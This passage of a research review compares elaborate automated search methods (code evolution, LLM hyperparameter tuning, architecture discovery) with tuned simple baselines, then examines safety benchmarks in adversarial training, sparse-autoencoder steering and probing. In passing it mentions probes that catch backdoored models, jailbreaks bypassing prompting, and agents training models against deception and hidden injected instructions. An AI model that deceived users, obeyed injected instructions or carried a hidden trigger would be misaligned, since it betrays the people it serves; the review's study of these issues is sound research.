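*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two such baselines. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly, scores every program and keeps the best. This is random search, with the language model supplying the random draws. Sequential conditioned sampling starts with a batch of 20 programs. For each later program, it shows the model three programs and their scores, drawn at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors. It restarts from scratch after ten batches. Neither baseline favors high-scoring programs in its prompts.

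The first test used nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's list. In circle packing, for example, a program must place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap and is scored by the sum of their radii. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models and got the same prompt, which contained minimal background knowledge.

| Problem (and better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
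|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Max-min distance ratio (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
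| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on two. Against sequential sampling, it won on three, tied on two and lost on four. This is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery added little over sequential sampling, though independent sampling looks slightly weaker than ShinkaEvolve. Matching ShinkaEvolve also doesn't always mean a strong result. On the kissing problem, all three methods fell far short of 592, which mathematicians had reached before AlphaEvolve.

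Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. They had enough samples from the baselines to estimate how often each would match that one run. Suppose independent sampling has produced n programs, c of which score at least as well as ShinkaEvolve's best, and the budget pays for k programs. The chance of a match is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a

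The resulting confidence intervals account for chance variation in the baselines' scores but treat ShinkaEvolve's single score as fixed. ShinkaEvolve's score also depends on chance. In a separate experiment with the minimal prompt, it reached its circle-packing score from the table in only one of three runs.

The researchers took care to test ShinkaEvolve fairly. They adjusted its default settings, which were not competitive at this budget, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

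They repeated the comparison on two kinds of programming task. The first was a set of ten machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a code-evolution system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, while independent sampling did so on only two. Seeing earlier programs clearly helped here, and both baselines also needed an added step in which the model fixed programs that crashed. The second was a set of ten hard optimization problems, with 50 programs per method. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them, though with so few programs, ShinkaEvolve may not have had time to benefit from its selection rule.

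### Hints in the prompt

The circle-packing prompt supplied with ShinkaEvolve includes the best known sum of radii, a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and the name of a suitable optimization library. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known sum in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with the minimal prompt and everything else unchanged.

Six runs are too few to establish the size of this effect. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three hinted runs would succeed by chance one time in five. But the result fits the 2020 tuning competition, where background knowledge also helped several programs. If a developer tests a new system with an expert prompt and an old one with a plain prompt, the difference in results may come from the prompts.

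Sharing the prompt does not fully solve the problem either. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's hints to the baselines, both found worse packings than without hints. They suspect that the prompt's writers watched ShinkaEvolve fail and then added hints to correct its particular mistakes. A fair comparison would probably give every method a minimal prompt or put equal effort into writing hints for each. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) partly follows this advice by giving its system and OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, the same task description, starting program, evaluator and language model.

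### A better formulation beat a better search

The uncertainty inequality shows how much results depend on how people formulate the problem. The task is to find a function that makes a constant as small as possible. Mathematicians had built the function from the first four terms of a series and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines searched over the coefficients of those four terms, and all reached 0.3521.

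Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to keep the computation stable. With the same $20 budget, every method found a bound of 0.3482. The search had improved the bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by a further 0.0039, about 20 times as much. They also narrowed the search space by capping the radius of each circle at 0.1. All three methods then got the same total of 2.514, well below the 2.636 they could otherwise approach.

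This matches the finding from the DARTS space. Within a fixed search space, several strategies reach about the same limit, and a person raises that limit by changing the space. A language model could in principle propose the new space itself, but the systems in this comparison kept the space fixed. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports gains from a related change, in which people altered the kind of program the model has to write and added a classical optimization method called basin-hopping.

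### Keeping only the best program

One selection rule does seem to help. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, drew a batch of edits to one program, replaced the program with the best edit if that edit scored at least as well, and repeated. The method stores only the current program. They compared it with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program, and gave both methods the same number of model outputs.

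With three seeds per method, keeping the best program beat repeated sampling on circle packing and on Erdős' minimum overlap. The two methods did not differ significantly on sums and differences of sets. The best circle packing also set a record among published methods, but it beat the previous record by only about 0.000000007. AlphaEvolve's packing was about 0.0001 worse than the new record.

These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues, whose baselines never favored high scores. Beck and colleagues used smaller open models and many more samples, almost 13,000 per run on circle packing, which gives a selection rule more time to improve results. Both groups found that a method simple enough to describe in a few sentences could compete with elaborate ones.

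Beck and colleagues also tried adjusting the language model's weights during the search. This raised the average score of its programs but lowered the best score, because excellent programs, already rare, became rarer. The average score is therefore a poor measure of progress for a search that keeps only its best result.

### Scaffolds picked for their luck

Scores in the mathematical problems have almost no noise, since a packing is either valid or not. Gideoni and colleagues also studied scaffold design, where scores are very noisy. A scaffold is a program that chains several calls to a language model, for example to draft, criticize and revise an answer.

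The scaffolds had to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions each year, using a small model called GPT-4.1-nano. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS each searched for a good scaffold. Each method scored a candidate by running it three times on the 2024 questions, which gives 90 answers. The 2025 questions served as the test. As a simple control, the researchers asked the model each question five or ten times and took the most common answer.

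This majority vote beat every searched scaffold on the test. Its accuracy fell by about 5 points from 2024 to 2025, probably because the questions were harder, while the searched scaffolds fell by more than 10. The researchers also ran the scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions and found that the accuracies that had won the search were too high. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of scoring higher than a run of the one from independent sampling, so the two were about equally good.

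Selection bias can explain most of the extra drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 passes through the questions to bring the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to 0.5 points. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so at three passes it would be about 2.2 points. The best score among 50 equally good candidates should then exceed their average by about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points. A false gain of that size would account for the difference between a 5-point drop and a 10-point one, although the match is only rough because the real candidates differed in quality and some methods evaluated more than 50 of them.

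Scoring every candidate 60 times would cost too much, because a single evaluation typically costs between $1 and $10. The researchers instead used an evaluation cascade:

1. Score every candidate on a small number of answers.
2. Take the best fraction, such as the top 20%, and score those again with many more passes.
3. Choose the winner from the second set of scores.

With 50 candidates, for example, running three passes on each and ten more on the top ten takes 250 passes, while running ten on every candidate takes 500. The second round exposes candidates that were merely lucky in the first. But both rounds use the 2024 questions, so detecting a scaffold that happens to suit those questions requires testing it on the 2025 questions.

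For the final choice, they replaced average accuracy with the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals. The two measures can rank scaffolds differently. A scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time averages 20.8%, which is higher than a scaffold that always scores 20%, but it loses to that scaffold in nine comparisons out of ten.

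With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the test and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. The cascade corrected how candidates were chosen, but the search still found nothing better than what a person could write in a few lines.

### Classical tuners on an agent's own task

The projects described so far compared programs written by language models with each other. Autoresearch, a small public project released by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, made it possible to test a language model against classical hyperparameter optimization. In autoresearch, an AI agent edits the training script of a language model with about 50 million parameters, runs the script for five minutes after each edit, and keeps the edit if the validation score improves.

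Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran nine methods on this task. A program extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, including the depth of the network, the batch size and several learning rates, and the researchers set a range for each by hand. The classical tuners could change only those settings, while the code-editing agent could rewrite the whole script. Every method got 24 hours of training on one graphics processor and three runs with different seeds. The score was bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts the validation text:

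bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over the text) / (number of bytes), where p is the probability given to each correct token

Lower scores are better, and Karpathy's original settings score about 0.991. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each method's best score over the three seeds.

| Method | What it can change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
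| Centaur, with Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Code editing by Claude Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Code editing by Qwen3.5 27B | whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5 27B choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

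TPE, a tuner from 2011, models which regions of the search space have produced good scores and samples those regions more often. It beat random search by 0.0105, more than six times the standard error of the difference. This result agrees with the 2020 competition, where methods that learned from earlier scores also won easily.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing by Claude Opus 4.6 still falls short of TPE, but the gap is 0.0002 with a standard error of about 0.0019, so three seeds cannot distinguish the two. An agent that could rewrite the entire script did about as well as a 15-year-old method adjusting 14 numbers and options. That result is less damaging to the agent than it first seems, because people had already picked sensible ranges for TPE, which made its search much easier. However, the 24 hours excluded the language models' inference time, which favored the agent.

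Language models did badly when they could only choose values for the 14 settings. Qwen3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored worse than random search and barely improved on the starting point. Its steps were about a twenty-fifth as large as those of random search, and it soon settled in one small region.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the ranking to runs that crashed because their settings required too much memory. More than half of random search's runs crashed, compared with 11% for TPE. But crashed runs end within 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 valid runs per seed, not many fewer than TPE's 280. Qwen3.5 27B had the worst score in the table even though only 1% of its runs crashed. Avoiding crashes helps, but it can't be the main reason TPE won.

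### What the hybrid's lead can show

Ferreira and colleagues' Centaur combines a language model with CMA-ES, a classical method that draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps adjusting the distribution's center, width and shape. On 30% of the trials, the language model receives those three quantities, the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials, and can replace the settings CMA-ES proposes, which it nearly always does. In one case it changed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware.

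With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur had the best average in the study, 0.0029 ahead of TPE. By a t-test with three seeds per method, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 0.1, so the lead is plausible but unproven. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that Centaur beats every classical method even with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, because that version led TPE by only 0.0002.

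It is also unclear whether the language model's knowledge produced the gain. In the run the researchers examined closely, the model made 32% of the proposals and 25% of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those of CMA-ES. They might still have helped by moving the search out of a poor region. Replacing the model's proposals with random changes on the same 30% of trials would test whether its knowledge mattered. Giving the model more control made the result worse. When Qwen3.5 27B made 80% of the proposals, the score was 0.9902, worse than random search.

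Each score is a method's best result on the validation text that guided its search, with no separate test, so all the scores are probably a little too good. The study also covers only one small training task. Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with stronger models, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison with them. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) develops the hybrid idea by giving an agent a statistical model of the scores to consult.

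### Greedy and elaborate agents on 18 tasks

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared strategies more widely. It gave six research agents the same language model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 experiments on each of 18 tasks, and repeated everything three times. The agents saw only validation scores and were scored on a hidden test set. The tasks included robustness to attacks, privacy, fairness and unlearning (making a model forget chosen data), so some are close to the work of agents that optimize safety metrics.

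The score for each task was the improvement over the original code as a share of the metric's full range:

max(0, (agent's score − original score) / |best possible − worst possible|)

The simplest strategy, autoresearch's greedy rule, keeps an edit only if it improves the validation score. It averaged 0.192. The most complex, a four-stage tree search from a system called The AI Scientist v2, averaged 0.193. The other four strategies had averages from 0.132 to 0.178.

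The first two are effectively tied. On one task, continual learning, the tree search's three results had a standard deviation of 0.339. That alone gives its average over all 18 tasks a standard error of about 0.011, ten times the gap between the two. The larger gaps also depend on a few tasks. About half of greedy search's lead over the weakest agent comes from a single privacy task, where greedy search scored 0.575 and the weakest agent scored 0.011.

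Greedy search lost to the tree search on one task in learning from unlabeled images, scoring 0.003 against 0.113. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works when many small edits help and stalls when few do. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when progress stops, and it averaged 0.208. They designed it after seeing the other agents' results and tested it on the same 18 tasks, so its small lead needs to be confirmed on new tasks.

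None of the six agents used plain repeated sampling, so the benchmark can't test whether even the greedy rule was necessary. Its results do show that a high average alone doesn't justify a complex strategy. The number of tokens an agent used was unrelated to how much it improved the code.

### Do agents search architectures or tune settings?

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues that language models do much more than tune. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days, all on recognizing collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment combined one of six pretrained networks that turn video frames into features, one of five networks that process those features over time, and various training settings.

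Li's two main claims are that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores and that the agents beat random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. Average precision measures how reliably the model ranks collisions above ordinary driving, with a maximum of 1.

The 94% describes the search space more than the agents, because networks in this space differ greatly in quality and any method would discover that. On a second dataset, Li used 31 random configurations with no language model, and architecture still explained 75% of the variation. The 94% also depends on how often the agents tried each combination, and it dropped to 50% when Li took ten experiments from each. Most of the effect came from the pretrained network. Among experiments that used the best pretrained network, the choice of the second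 network explained 3.5% of the variation.

The comparison gave the agents a larger experiment budget than random search. Li started counting the agents' 50 experiments only after engineers had fixed the last of four serious bugs. By then the agents had run more than 7,000 experiments and settled on the best pretrained network, while random search began with nothing. The agents' lead after 50 experiments therefore doesn't show that their strategy was better. When Li shuffled the agents' later experiments into random order, the best of the first 50 averaged 0.988, slightly above what the agents achieved in their own order.

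One bug caused the system to evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data, and others made it silently ignore settings that the agents had chosen. The agents kept optimizing despite these errors, and it was people who found them. Li also developed the software that ran the experiments, and no one else has checked the result. The remaining finding, that agents can pick a much better pretrained network from a short list, is believable but modest.

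A direct way to answer Li's question is to look at what agents change. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI4AI-Bench* with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent had four hours to improve the training algorithm in one of ten research projects. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored it with a metric that the agent couldn't query. They ran and scored the project's original code in the same way.

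Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the learning procedure and changed things like hyperparameters, training length or model size. Those submissions averaged 0.126 on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The 122 that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226. Agents with more reasoning effort changed the learning procedure far more often, so the extra effort may explain part of the difference.

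The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, so newer agents can improve on published training code under an equal budget. But 124 of the 290 attempts performed worse than the original algorithm. Chi and colleagues compared the attempts with the original code, not a tuned version of it, so their results don't show how much of the gain a tuner such as TPE could have found.

### 105 new architectures

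The most ambitious claim for language-model architecture search comes from *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its system, ASI-ARCH, searched for linear attention designs, which replace a Transformer's growing memory of earlier text with a fixed-size summary. One agent proposed a design and wrote its code, another trained it, and a third analyzed the results for the next round. The agents could also consult a database that the researchers had compiled from about 100 papers on linear attention.

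The search ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The researchers tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as new state-of-the-art designs, and then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points over 14 tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat it by 0.34.

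Comparing the best of five designs from the search with a single human design favors the search. The five averaged 0.56 points above DeltaNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.34. If all five were equally good, the best score would be expected to beat their average by 0.39 through chance alone. It beat the average by 0.41, so nothing suggests that the winner was a better design than the other four. It is fairer to compare the five designs' average lead over DeltaNet, 0.56 points, with the human design's lead of 0.34, a difference of about 0.2 points.

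Differences that small are hard to interpret without repeated training runs, and Xu and colleagues give one score per design. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet by human researchers, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, mostly because of one reading test. Nearly a third of the winner's lead also comes from one test. The five designs beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the eight accuracy tests that had guided the search, but by 0.29 points, less than half as much, on six new ones.

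Training speed is another concern. The search stopped a candidate only if it trained at less than half the baseline's speed, and the best designs add several parallel paths to DeltaNet. The five final models and the competing models all trained on 15 billion tokens. The Evolved Transformer looked good under a similar rule that equalized training steps, but it lost its advantage when researchers accounted for compute.

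Xu and colleagues present the almost linear growth in successful designs with the number of experiments as evidence that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. Independent sampling would produce the same pattern, because each draw would have the same chance of success. If the agents had been learning from their results, successes should have become more frequent.

The team later repeated the whole process twice on a smaller scale with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both runs improved at a similar rate. This suggests that the search is stable but doesn't confirm how much the final models improved. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, so it is not an independent test. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) cites the system as earlier work, but no outside group appears to have published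 a rerun.

A useful rerun would include repeated sampling. Researchers could give the same language model the same database but no earlier results, ask it for a few hundred variants of DeltaNet, and train each variant at 20 million parameters. In the original search, 76% of the candidates beat the baseline at that size. If the independent variants did so about as often, the language model and the papers in its database would account for the original result.

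## Safety metrics on which tuned simple methods caught up

The gains examined so far were mostly in accuracy, compute and prediction. Comparisons of safety scores can go wrong in the same way. In three cases, a newer method looked better, or at least very promising, until someone tuned a simple method properly or included one that earlier comparisons had left out. People did the research in all three cases, without automated search.

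### Adversarial training that ran too long

A small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier mistake it for something else. Adversarial training defends against this by training on changed images. For each image x with label y, the program looks for the allowed change δ that raises the network's loss the most. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that worst-case loss:

minimize over θ: the sum over all images of [max over allowed δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

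On CIFAR-10, an allowed change usually moves each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The program finds the change, δ, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few steps that increase the loss and returns to the allowed range after each one. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under such an attack.

TRADES, a method from 2019, replaced the loss with two terms:

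loss(f(x), y) + β × max over allowed δ of KL(f(x + δ), f(x))

KL measures how far the predicted probabilities for the changed image are from those for the original. A larger β favors steady predictions over accuracy on original images. The original TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4%, which many researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on basic adversarial training.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that researchers had been running the basic method for too long. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images as training continues. With adversarial training, robust error on test images dropped just after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose, even though the loss on training images kept falling, a pattern they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the basic method's robust error fell to 43.2%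 but was 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a smaller allowed change to each image, continued training raised robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

TRADES overfitted too. Its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. The published TRADES result, a robust error of 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also stopped the basic method early, using the architecture and attack from the TRADES paper, they got a slightly lower robust error of 42.3%.

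The missing baseline was therefore the old method with early stopping, which needs very little tuning. Both results are a little optimistic because the researchers chose the checkpoints by test error. This bias was small in a separate check with a smaller network, where Rice and colleagues got 46.9% robust error when they chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images and 46.7% when they chose it by test error. They also tried penalizing large weights, masking patches of images and blending images together. When they trained to the end with these methods, none did as well as early stopping.

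### What remained of the newer method's lead

This comparison was also flawed, because Rice and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.0005 while the TRADES developers had used 0.0002. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found three different values of weight decay across 21 adversarial training methods. Pang and colleagues trained the two methods compared here with both 0.0005 and 0.0002. The table gives the accuracy of each under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

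| Weight decay | Basic method (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7 | 50.9 |
| 0.0005 | 52.2 | 53.8 |

The basic method with the larger weight decay beats TRADES with the smaller one, which is the comparison Rice and colleagues made. With equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 1.6 to 2.2 points. Changing the weight decay improved the basic method by 3.5 points, more than switching to TRADES did, much as the training recipe mattered more than the architecture in image networks. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, so a researcher who tuned only for that accuracy would have missed the effect.

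Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tested whether TRADES's lead over the basic method was larger than chance would produce. They trained the basic method ten times with early stopping and got a robust accuracy of 50.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. TRADES scored 51.91% with the same training settings. When they added 500,000 unlabeled images, the basic method scored 58.41% and TRADES 59.45%. Both leads are more than four times that standard deviation. The TRADES figures come from the better of two training runs, which should add only about 0.1 points. MART, a later method, matched TRADES without the extra images but lost its advantage over the basic method with them.

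TRADES thus kept its gain over the basic method under equal training settings, but the gain was only about a point, and it shrank when the basic method was tuned further. TRADES can use β to trade ordinary accuracy for robustness, and the basic method can make a similar trade by training against larger changes than it will face in testing. With changes 1.2 times as large, the basic method scored 51.81% without the extra images and 58.77% with them, which leaves TRADES ahead by 0.1 and 0.7 points. The first gap is well within the noise, and the second is about twice the standard deviation expected for a difference between two runs.

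The extra images themselves produced a much larger gain. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, they raised the basic method's robust accuracy by 7.6 points. Rice and colleagues found that extra images were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping, reducing robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. These results are strong evidence of a better network, but they don't show that an algorithm does better on an equal budget, because the networks with extra images learned from more information.

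Most later progress also came from data, scale and general training techniques. Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES with larger networks, a different activation function and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from recent training steps. They raised the record for robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.2% without extra images and from 59.5% to 65.9% with them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a recipe that keeps the TRADES loss and weight averaging and adds artificially generated training images. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the changed images also fool people.

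*VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture to examine how much accuracy the robust models lose on ordinary images. Robust accuracy doesn't show this loss.

### Steering a language model without a prompt

The second case concerns two tasks, steering and concept detection. Steering means changing a language model's behavior, for example by making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. Concept detection means deciding whether a text involves a given concept, often from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text.

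Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed promising for both. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. It learns the features without labeled data, by reconstructing the activations from as few of them as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, and a researcher can strengthen a feature to steer the original model.

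*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier steering benchmarks compared only a few methods on very small problems. The main missing baseline was prompting, which means telling the model to include a given concept. *AxBench* tests 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The researchers generated 144 labeled texts per concept for methods that learn from examples.

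The simplest of these methods is difference-in-means. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it:

w = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

For detection, it multiplies a new activation by w and sums the result, so a high score suggests the concept is present. For steering, it adds αw to the activations while the model writes, where α sets the strength. A linear probe works the same way but learns w by training a classifier.

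The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a method scores a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

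| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (cheap finetuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting steered far better than any SAE and needed very little tuning. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and there was no strength to adjust. The methods that change activations were tuned more. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose one using five instructions and scored it on five others.

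The results for simple linear methods are mixed. Difference-in-means beat SAEs on both detection and steering, while the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, a linear method that learns detection and steering together. It scored 0.543 on steering, close to LoRA, and nearly matched the best detectors.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection came from their feature labels. Using the 144 labeled texts to choose a feature, instead of going by the feature labels, closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. Still, the resulting SAE detector was barely better than a classifier that counts words, so the generated texts probably contain obvious verbal clues. Better detection didn't improve steering.

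SAEs can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, which is their one clear advantage over the supervised methods, which need a list of concepts in advance. Prompting has a known weakness, since users can sometimes bypass it with a jailbreak. *AxBench* scores only the quality of steered replies, so it can't show whether changing activations would be harder to bypass.

### Better labels for the same features

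Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would improve SAE steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. They then removed rare tags and features unlikely to affect the output, and kept the best 50 matches. With these labels, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but did not outperform prompting.

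The match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it appears, because the LoRA score came from the original concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen used new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the simple tags were easier to understand, so LoRA might have improved too. The SAEs also got more tuning than before, with 20 strengths and 20 replies at each strength. The 50 matched concepts were ones for which the SAE already had a good feature. Finetuning LoRA on the same tags would give an equal comparison.

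Even so, the original benchmark probably underestimated SAEs. The new labels closed most of the gap to prompting on the rating for including the concept, and they worked at a layer that the researchers had not used for tuning. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports another gain for sparse features. On five of six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new, its method steered better than two alternatives that also change activations. On the "understand" level, it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for a similar optimization without sparse features. This supports using sparse features within activation steering but doesn't show whether they can beat a prompt.

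### A fairer baseline for probes

A third comparison concerns probes, small classifiers that read a fact from a model's activations. Safety researchers have used them to catch models trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. SAE features might make good inputs for a probe, especially when labeled data is scarce, because a few relevant features could replace thousands of raw activation values.

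In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets. Their baselines were five standard kinds of classifier on raw activations, each with ten hyperparameter settings. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

They then tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the baselines. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first from the baselines alone and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes won on validation for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Some of those wins were probably luck. SAE probes also did not help on average with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a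 change in the type of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (an AUROC of 0.99) but poorly in French (0.64).

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Those probes used each feature's highest value across all the words in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they gave their SAE probes the whole text on 60 of the datasets, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still saw only the last token. The Anthropic researchers had given their baseline the whole text by taking the highest value of each raw activation, which works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens matter:

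score = Σ a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence for a "yes". This stronger baseline has only two vectors to learn. When it was added to the comparison, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats this as direct evidence that the baseline mattered, but cautions that the baseline can't explain every disagreement between studies that used different models, features and classifiers.

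Later SAE designs have narrowed the gap only a little. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones on the SAEBench benchmark but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features were known. Probes trained on the correct answers had an average F1 of 0.974, where 1 means no false alarms or misses, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that kept part of the network at random values, a control similar to drawing an architecture at random. On probes using five features, the partly random versions were only 3 to 8% worse.

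SAE features did help Kantamneni and colleagues notice problems in their data. One feature for ungrammatical text led them to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. Logistic regression on raw activations could also find mislabeled sentences once the researchers knew to look. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

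## AI agents that train models to score better on alignment benchmarks

In the three safety cases above, people proposed the new methods and later tuned the old ones. Chen and colleagues instead had AI agents, which they call automated alignment researchers (AARs), propose the methods. The agents trained small language models to avoid ten alignment failures, such as deceiving users or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For all ten, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the models probably improved. It is less clear whether the agents' search caused the improvement, because Chen and colleagues did not compare it with random search or a tuned standard method on an equal budget.

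### How the agents searched

For each failure, the researchers chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents first wrote a shared survey of published methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. The agent reads the survey, its own notes and a leaderboard of all five agents' results, then picks a method to try.
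2. It writes the training code and a short paper that describes the method before any results exist.
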